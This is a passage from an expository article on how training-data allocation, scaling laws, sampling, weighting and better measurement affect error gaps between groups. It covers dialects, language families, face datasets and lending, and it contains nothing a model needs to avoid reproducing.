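Here γ sets the overall level of the ratio, and Δ is the majority's exponent minus the minority's, which is 0.05 − 0.04 = +0.01 in the example. The gap widens if Δ is positive, narrows if it is negative and stays the same if it is zero.

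The ratio between two losses can grow while the difference between them shrinks. If two losses fell from 2.00 and 2.20 to 1.00 and 1.15, the ratio would rise from 1.10 to 1.15, but the difference would fall from 0.20 to 0.15. Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in usefulness in large models.

### Academic subjects and English dialects

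They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections: openly licensed text, filtered web text, and web text mixed with synthetic rewrites. At each of seven compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, they trained models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more text. They then fitted the laws to the best model at each budget. These budgets are far smaller than those of today's leading models.

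On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the other subject areas caught up with science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

| Training text | Subject area | Behind STEM at 10^18 | Behind STEM at 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed | Humanities | 29% | 5% or less |
| Openly licensed | Social sciences | 16% | 5% or less |
| Openly licensed | Other, such as health and business | 19% | 5% or less |
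| Filtered web | Humanities | 21% | 12% |
| Filtered web | Social sciences | 8% | 2% |
| Filtered web | Other, such as health and business | 4% | level |

With the third collection, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 for STEM and from 3.16 to a predicted 1.61 for the humanities. The ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which implies an exponent of about −0.05. The exponent for the humanities in the filtered web text was about −0.02.

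Gaps between dialects changed much more slowly. Held and colleagues tested the models on written English from the United States and ten other places, including Canada, Nigeria, Singapore and Sri Lanka. As compute grew, the gap with US English narrowed for some regions, widened for others and showed no clear change for the rest. The ratios changed by roughly 1% or less for each tenfold increase in compute (exponents between about −0.004 and +0.004).

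The regions that gained most had the most English-speaking internet users when the test texts were collected. Across the three collections, the correlation between the number of users and the trend was 0.82 to 0.84. A likely reason is that larger online populations write more of the text that models learn from, but the researchers did not measure how much of the training data came from each region. The three correlations also come from the same few regions, so they are not independent evidence.

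Increasing compute also changes both model size and the amount of training text, so Held and colleagues ran a further experiment that varied one at a time. Larger models trained on the same amount of text shifted the gaps much as before. More text for a model of fixed size lowered every region's loss but left the gaps almost unchanged. Because the added text had the same mix of dialects, the study cannot separate the effect of a group's own text from the effect of other groups' text, which Rolf and colleagues' law for classifiers can do.

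### A scaling law for language families

Shares of the training text differ far more between languages than the dialect study could measure. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, trained more than 100 models on 23 languages from five families. They propose that a family's loss is

(E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × share^(−γ)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the total number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and share is the family's part of that text. The other letters are constants fitted to each family. The part in brackets is the loss the model would have if all its training text came from that family. The remaining factor is the penalty for having only a share.

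The exponent γ ranged from 0.068 for Germanic languages to 0.131 for Indic ones, so halving a family's share raises its loss by 5% and 10% respectively. γ did not depend on the model's size or the amount of training text. If that holds in general, larger training runs lower every family's loss but not the proportional penalty for a small share. The table shows the measured penalties when each family's share was proportional to the amount of text available.

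| Language family | Share of training text | Penalty, 85 million parameters | Penalty, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 28.1% | 9% | 10% |
| Romance | 26.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Slavic | 24.5% | 16% | 13% |
| Sino-Tibetan (Chinese only) | 13.0% | 24% | 25% |
| Indic | 7.9% | 41% | 41% |

With 14 times as many parameters, the Indic penalty was the same.

The recommended mixture also depends on how the developer combines the losses. Loss per token is much lower for Indic languages than for Germanic ones, partly because the software that divides text into tokens treats them differently. Minimising the plain sum of the losses therefore gives Indic languages only 12% of the text. Dividing each loss by the loss the model could achieve on that language family alone raises the Indic share to 30%.

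The formula has no term for the rest of the mixture. To test this, He and colleagues fixed the share of Romance languages at 20% or 50% and varied the split between Germanic and Slavic ones. The Romance loss hardly changed. When they divided the Indic languages between two groups, more text for one group lowered the other's loss. The independence they found is therefore between language families, and a single small language such as Catalan can still benefit from text in a related language such as Spanish.

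Later work found that language families also affect one another. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) held Chinese at 5% of the training text and replaced Japanese text with Spanish. Although the three languages belong to different families, the loss on Chinese changed, probably because Japanese shares many characters and words with Chinese. The family law predicts no change, so it explained none of the variation. Cao and colleagues replaced a language's own share with a weighted sum of all the languages' shares, weighting each by how much its text helps the target language. Their law explained 93% of the variation. When they tested it on random mixtures, they excluded those in which any language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, so it may not hold for the smallest languages.

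Their results also show how maximising an average can favour a large group. They used the law to find the mixture with the highest average accuracy across five languages on a common-sense test. The mixture was 95.7% English, 4% Croatian and 0.1% each of German, French and Spanish. Its average accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares of the five languages.

### Help and crowding out

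Text in other languages can harm a language with little training data by replacing its text or by competing for the model's capacity. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects in models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters trained on 30 languages. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, the average loss on non-English languages began to rise once English exceeded about 40% of the text. When the researchers instead kept the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English to it, that loss stayed about the same even at 60% English.

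In that experiment, the harm came from losing text in the other languages, not from the English itself. This differs from the single average in the earlier section, where added majority data moved the minority's prediction away from its true value. A language model can usually identify the language of a text, so it can learn separate patterns for each language if it has enough capacity. But these results are averages over 29 languages, so they could miss harm to one of them.

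Comparisons of individual language pairs are less reassuring. *ATLAS*, the study of transfer between 38 languages, compared models trained half on one language and half on another with models trained on one alone. If the second language made no difference, the bilingual model would need twice as many tokens to reach the same loss on the first. *ATLAS* estimated that the average pair needed more than twice as many, though languages with the same script interfered with each other less. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while training with any other language hurt performance on Urdu and Pashto.

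More capacity reduces this interference. For models trained on equal amounts of K languages, *ATLAS* fits

loss = constant + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / (tokens per language)^β

Quadrupling the number of languages raises the term for model size by 16% and lowers the term for data by 5%, because training on one language helps with the others to some extent. To keep the same loss, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

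Several 2026 studies agree that the outcome depends on the language and the model's capacity. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that adding languages during post-training most helped those with little data. Performance clearly declined only in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on one of two tasks. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which compares models trained with equal text per language, warns that a model can perform well on average and still perform poorly in some languages.

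In speech translation, *MGhana-ST* (2026) reports that training on four Ghanaian varieties together made translation worse for two of them. BLEU, a score for translation quality, fell from 15.5 to 8.5 for Ewe and from 47.6 to 42.5 for Fante, but hardly changed for Ga and Twi. Fante had the least data, at 1.6 hours of speech. Ewe was the least related to the others, but its recordings also came from a different source, so the language itself may not explain the drop.

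### Gaps between languages in recent models

Tests of finished models give mixed results on whether the gaps are closing. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen-3.5 on the same tasks in 11 languages. The larger models generally did better, but English's lead over the average of the other ten languages was 8.1, 7.5, 10.4 and 12.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compared accuracy on questions in English and in their original languages, and found no reliable evidence that the gap narrows in larger open-weight models.

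By contrast, *M-GATE* (2026) found that across successive model releases, translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little data and from 0.82 to 0.85 for languages with a lot. Part of the difference is because the second group had less room to improve. But if 1 is a perfect score, the first group's shortfall still shrank by a larger proportion, 27% compared with 17%.

These findings can all be true because newer releases differ from older ones in their training data and methods as well as their size. Languages with little data can therefore catch up over time, even if enlarging a given model does not help them do so. *ÜberWeb* (2026) argues that carefully selecting text in each language can improve on existing scaling laws, because poor data limits models more than their capacity does.

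### One metric for every community

All these comparisons apply the same measure of quality to every group. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, object that communities may disagree about what counts as good output. A developer could judge a text-prediction tool by how quickly people write, how much they edit or how many suggestions they accept, and these measures can give different results. They argue that such conflicts become more likely as models reach more people, so a scaling law for a single metric may not describe progress for everyone. They do not measure whether quality fell for any community as models grew.

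Measuring each group separately partly answers the objection. The dialect results show which regions fall behind as the average improves. Diaz and Madaio accept that such breakdowns expose disparities, but point out that the breakdowns still rely on one metric. A low loss on Nigerian English means that a model predicts Nigerian writing well, but it does not show whether Nigerian users want replies in that style or find its replies useful. Held and colleagues acknowledge that the link between loss on a dialect and usefulness to its speakers is not well studied.

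A developer could also ask each community what it values and track how well models meet those values as the models grow. This would work where communities need different things and the model can adapt to each of them. If communities want incompatible answers to the same question, the developer can measure how far apart they are but can't use that measurement to decide which answer the model should give.

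## Which intervention suits which cause of a gap?

A developer who finds a gap between groups can collect more data, reweight the existing data, change the model or measure people better. These remedies address different causes, so the developer first needs to find out what is causing the gap.

### Diagnosis by learning curves

Two plots of a group's test error help identify the cause of a gap. For the first, the developer trains models on, say, 100, 200, 400 and 800 records from the group while keeping the other groups' records fixed. For the second, the developer keeps the group's records fixed and varies the number from other groups. Several random draws at each size show how much of a change could be due to chance.

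| More of the group's own records | More records from other groups | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| error falls | error falls | too few examples overall | whichever records reduce the error most for their cost |
| error falls | error stays flat | too few examples from the group | collecting from that group |
| error falls | error rises | a shared model that suits the other groups | group-specific terms or more weight |
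| error stays flat | error stays flat | noise, missing features or too simple a model | a more flexible model, then better measurements |

The curve in the first plot can fall for two reasons. Adding the group's records gives the model more examples to learn from, but it also raises the group's share of the training data, and so its influence on a shared model. To separate the two effects, the developer can keep the same records and raise the group's weight. If the error falls about as much, the group probably lacked weight rather than examples.

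Flat curves are harder to interpret because they can result from noise or from a model that cannot fit the group. Training a more flexible model on the same records helps to distinguish these causes, since the noise is the same for both models. Chen and colleagues warn that a curve's floor is hard to estimate, so a curve that looks flat may still be falling slowly.

### Too few examples

*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) uses learning curves to decide how many records to buy from each group. In its hypothetical example, two equally large groups have losses of 5 and 3. The first group's curve is steep and the second's is nearly flat, so the developer buys records only for the first group, and its loss falls to 2. The average loss drops from 4 to 2.4, and the average difference between each group's loss and that average drops from 1 to 0.5. Buying equal numbers for both groups would spend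 half the budget on the second group, whose loss would barely fall.

Records from some groups also cost more. Under the scaling law in *Representation Matters*, with an exponent of 1, the best number of records from a group is proportional to

√(prevalence × σ_g² / price per record)

If minority records cost four times as much as majority records, the best ratio of minority to majority records is half what it would be at equal prices.

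Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot sample can guide later collection. They drew 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews from the Goodreads data, fitted their scaling law and calculated the split with the lowest forecast worst-group loss. They then drew new training sets with that split, with an even split and with the population's proportions. Over ten pilots, the recommended split had the lowest average worst-group loss at every size, without raising the population loss. The recommendations themselves varied widely:

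| Size of the new training set | Lowest recommended share | Highest recommended share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 14% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% | 82% |

These appear to be the shares for history reviews, which had the lower error. At 5,000 reviews, 0.02% is a single review, far too few for the fitted curve to be reliable. For 40,000 reviews, one pilot would have led a developer to collect almost no history reviews and another to collect mostly history reviews. A developer can check for this instability by refitting the curves on resamples of the pilot. Tae and Whang's system buys data in batches and updates the curves after each one, which avoids forecasting far beyond the data.

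### Sampling from the worst-off group

Another approach does without forecasts and repeatedly collects from whichever group currently has the highest loss. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, give a simple version:

1. Measure the model's loss on a fixed comparison set from each group.
2. Draw a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
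3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on that example.
4. Repeat for T rounds and average the parameters of all the models.

For convex losses, such as those used in linear and logistic regression, they prove that

expected worst-group loss ≤ lowest achievable worst-group loss + W × L / √T + 2 × R

Here W is the greatest distance the parameters can move from their starting point, L limits how steeply the loss can change, and R bounds the error in the measured group losses. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the middle term. R depends on the size of the smallest comparison set, so a group with few held-out records weakens the guarantee no matter how long sampling continues.

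Abernethy and colleagues tested the method on 101,766 hospital records, predicting which patients would be readmitted. It lowered test error for the two oldest age groups compared with ordinary training. In two smaller datasets, the worst group's loss fell while other groups' losses typically rose, though the researchers measured these losses on the training data.

A method that always samples from the group with the highest measured loss may stop sampling a group too soon, because a group's measured loss can be low by luck. To prevent this, *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) adds a margin for uncertainty to each group's loss and requires a minimum number of examples from every group. In a simulated task where the best mix drew 23% of its examples from the easier group, this method approached that mix, while a version without these safeguards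 often settled on a wrong one.

Their guarantee is that, under certain assumptions, the best model for the collected mix of groups has a worst-group risk close to that of the best model for the ideal mix. The difference shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, and no method can improve on that rate in general. The bound on the difference is eight times as large if the smallest share in the ideal mix is 5% instead of 20%.

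When models predicted gender from face images, accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up 14% of the data. Adaptive sampling gave clearly higher worst-group accuracy than either equal sampling or sampling in the dataset's own proportions.

Sometimes records are plentiful but labels are expensive, as when doctors must read scans. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, choose which examples to label within each group. Their method spends most labels where the remaining candidate models disagree. Where the models agree, they all have the same error, so the method can estimate it for all of them by checking just one. Up to constants and some logarithms, the number of labels needed is

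(ν²/ε² + 1) × G × d × θ² × log²(1/ε) + G × log(1/ε)/ε²

where G is the number of groups, d is the VC dimension, ν is the lowest achievable worst-group error and θ measures how slowly disagreement disappears as poor models drop out. With two groups, d = 100, θ = 2 and ε = 5 percentage points, this gives about 17,000 labels if ν is 5%, compared with 121,000 for a method that chooses only the group. If ν is 20%, it gives about 124,000, so the advantage disappears when outcomes are hard to predict.

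### When one group absorbs the budget

Sampling from the worst-off group wastes data if that group's error comes from noise. In the US census income data, Shekhar and colleagues found that logistic regression could reach only about 80.5% accuracy for white men, even when trained on them alone. White men made up 63% of the data but were still the worst-served of four groups defined by race and sex. An adaptive sampler that targets the worst-off group would therefore keep collecting their records, even though other groups could still gain from more data.

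This case also violates an assumption behind Shekhar and colleagues' guarantee, which is that the best model for any group does worse on every other group. Abernethy and colleagues object that this assumption often fails in practice. Their own guarantee does not need it, but covers only the worst group's loss, so it does not rule out wasting data that would help other groups.

Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing some examples from the whole population and the rest from the worst-off group. If half come from the whole population, a group that makes up 10% of the population supplies about 5% of the data even if it is never the worst off. Shekhar and colleagues instead favour sampling from groups whose accuracy is still rising. In a simulation with one noisy group, this raised the other group's accuracy by an average of 4 points and left the worst-group accuracy about the same.

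*Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) measures each group's *regret*, the difference between its risk under the shared model and under the best model for that group alone. Suppose two groups have errors of 31% and 12% under the shared model, and would have errors of 30% and 5% under their own best models. The first group has the higher error, but its regret is 1 point, compared with 7 for the second. Targeting regret would direct effort to the second group, whose error could fall further. However, the developer has to estimate each group's best achievable risk, which is hardest for small groups.

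Cousins also warns against minimising only the largest regret, because a group with an unusually good model of its own could then block any compromise. A *power mean* gives larger regrets more weight without ignoring the others. For regrets of 1 and 7 in two equally weighted groups, the ordinary average is 4, the power mean with exponent 2 is √((1² + 7²)/2) = 5, and the maximum is 7.

### Adding data and its costs to people

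Companies often respond to a critical audit by keeping their existing data and adding more. Hong and colleagues simulated this with three face datasets and three kinds of model, starting each time with images from a single racial group. Adding images from any group raised AUC for every group. Adding images from the group with the lowest initial AUC helped that group the most. Adding images from the best-served group widened the gap, even when the initial training data had no images from that group.

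It was therefore best to collect more data from the worst-served group, which was not always the group missing from the training data. Adding a group's own images also had less of an advantage over adding other groups' images when the group started with more training data. The simulations started with only one group, so they may overstate the gains for groups that already have some data.

Collecting data from a group can also harm its members. Hong and colleagues warn that collecting face images from marginalised groups can violate privacy and consent, and that face recognition can then be used to monitor those groups. They advise developers to assess these harms before collecting any data. But Alloula and colleagues warn that developers may use evidence that a group's share of the training data hardly matters as an excuse not to invest in its data. Even when a group needs no more training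 examples, developers need enough test records to measure the model's error on that group.

### Too little weight

Importance weighting can multiply each example's loss by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the training data. A minority with 5% of the population and 1% of the training records gets a weight of 5. If the two shares match, the weight is 1 and the group's loss is unchanged. To give such a group more influence, the developer has to choose a different target, such as equal influence for every group, or use group DRO.

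Rolf and colleagues prove that weights and allocation play complementary roles. A group's influence on the training loss is its share of the records times its weight, so many combinations give the same influence. They differ in how much the weighted loss varies by chance. For a fixed model and n records, its variance is

(1/n) × sum over groups of: share × weight² × variance of the group's loss

For a given set of influences, this is lowest when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its loss. If that standard deviation is the same in every group, the weights should be equal and the balancing should come entirely from the allocation. The table shows how much is lost by using weights instead, for 1,000 records and two groups with equal influence.

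| Minority records | Minority's weight | Majority's weight | Balanced records with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 640 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.53 | 190 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.51 | 40 |

With 50 minority records, weighting still estimates a fixed model's loss more precisely than undersampling, which would leave only 100 records in total. But this doesn't necessarily make a trained model more accurate. An overparameterised model can fit every example whatever the weights, which is why undersampling sometimes works better.

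Rolf and colleagues varied the groups' shares in their five datasets while keeping the total size fixed. They compared ERM with importance weighting on all five and with group DRO on the two image datasets. Importance weighting and group DRO helped most when one group had a very small share and helped less as the allocation improved, but neither fully made up for a poor allocation.

Group DRO lowered group losses more than importance weighting did, and at some extreme splits it also lowered the population loss. On the other three datasets, weighting had little effect on the random forests used for online courses and census income, and it raised the loss for book reviews. The comparison slightly favours the alternatives to ERM, because the researchers could tune those methods for each split but used one setting for ERM throughout.

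### A shared model that cannot fit both groups

If one model cannot fit both groups, reweighting only moves error between them. The developer can give the groups separate models or add terms to the shared model for the effects that differ. Separate models reduce a group's error only if the misfit they remove is greater than the extra estimation error, which for linear regression is roughly

noise variance × number of coefficients × (1/n_A − 1/n)

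where n_A is the group's number of records and n is the total. Suppose 20 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, predict an outcome with noise variance 1. Eighteen have the same effect in both groups, two have different effects, and the majority has nine times as many records as the minority. The table gives the minority's approximate excess error.

| Model | Effects differ by 0.5, 100 minority records | Effects differ by 0.1, 100 minority records | Effects differ by 0.1, 1,000 minority records |
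|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 0.425 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Separate models | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| Two separate effects, 18 shared | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.004 |

Separate models clearly beat the shared model only when the groups differ a lot. When the differences are small and there are 100 minority records, the minority's excess error is more than five times as high with separate models as with the shared one. Separating only the two effects that differ between the groups is the best or nearly the best option in every case.

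The developer rarely knows which effects differ, and testing all 20 on a small sample often picks out the wrong ones. Partial pooling avoids having to choose between fully shared and fully separate effects. Rolf and colleagues found that even adding group membership as a feature could worsen results for groups with small allocations, probably because the models had too few examples to learn the group-specific parts.

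Separate models, group-specific terms and post-processing all require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, which may be impossible or illegal. Targeted collection, importance weighting and group DRO need group labels only for training and testing, so they remain possible when a lender cannot use sex or ethnicity in its decisions. A more flexible shared model may also fit both groups if other features can be used to infer which patterns apply to each person.

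### Missing or noisy features

When the available features predict outcomes poorly, better measurements can help where more records cannot. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, argues that poor predictions do particular harm to qualified people from groups with lower average outcomes. If a lender knows little about an applicant, the best prediction stays close to the average for people with similar finances. In Reich's model, an applicant with true repayment ability a has an expected score of

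(1 − γ) × group average + γ × a

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. This happens even if the lender never sees group membership, because income, debt and assets differ between the groups.

For example, suppose the group averages are 0 and −1 and γ is 0.5 for both. Two applicants with an ability of 1, one from each group, then have expected scores of 0.5 and 0. If everyone with an ability above 0 would repay and the lender approves scores above 1, about 29% of creditworthy applicants in the first group get loans, compared with about 9% in the second. Raising γ to 0.8 for the second group, with the same total variation in ability, increases the share of its creditworthy applicants who get loans to about 23%.

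Reich proves that if predictions are imperfect, the group with the lower average repayment rate can have an equal or higher true positive rate only if it meets one of two conditions. The first is that it makes up a larger share of the people approved than of the people who would repay. The second is that its predictions are more accurate, meaning that its approvals are at least as likely to be correct as the other group's and its refusals are more likely to be correct. Affirmative action relies on the first condition, while what Reich calls *affirmative information* aims for the second by gathering more informative data about the disadvantaged group.

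Reich compared affirmative action with affirmative information in a simulation with US survey data, predicting whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. About 93% of people with more than a high school education did so, compared with 89% of the rest. The original scores used only assets, debt and income. For affirmative action, she lowered the less-educated group's cutoff until the two groups' true positive rates matched. For affirmative information, she kept the same cutoff but added variables for the less-educated group, such as food security, family structure and use of social programmes.

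Affirmative action initially raised the less-educated group's true positive rate more than affirmative information did. But once the simulated lender adjusted its cutoffs to maximise profit, affirmative information gave that group the higher rate, unless defaults cost the lender little. Affirmative information also left the other group's rate almost unchanged, whereas affirmative action lowered it.

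The extra variables reduced the less-educated group's mean squared error from 0.098 to 0.092, but this may exaggerate their benefit because the starting point was very weak. Predicting an 89% chance of repayment for everyone in the group would also give an error of about 0.098. The comparison leaves out the cost of collecting the data, and lenders using the method would ask disadvantaged applicants for sensitive details that others need not provide. Reich also notes that the method may work less well when the lender approves most applicants, because more accurate scores can push some people below the cutoff.

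Better features do not correct labels that measure the wrong thing. Abernethy and colleagues give the example of arrests, which are a poor measure of crime where policing is racially biased. A model can then become more accurate at predicting arrests while reproducing the bias. A subgroup's learning curve would still fall, because the test labels have the same flaw as the training labels.

If the labels are sound but the outcome is harder to predict for one group, even the best possible model may leave a gap. Chen and colleagues argue that trading accuracy for equality makes sense only when the model is close to the best possible and no further useful variables can be measured. Before that point, a fairness constraint may close the gap by raising the better-served group's error, when better data could have reduced the worse-served group's error.
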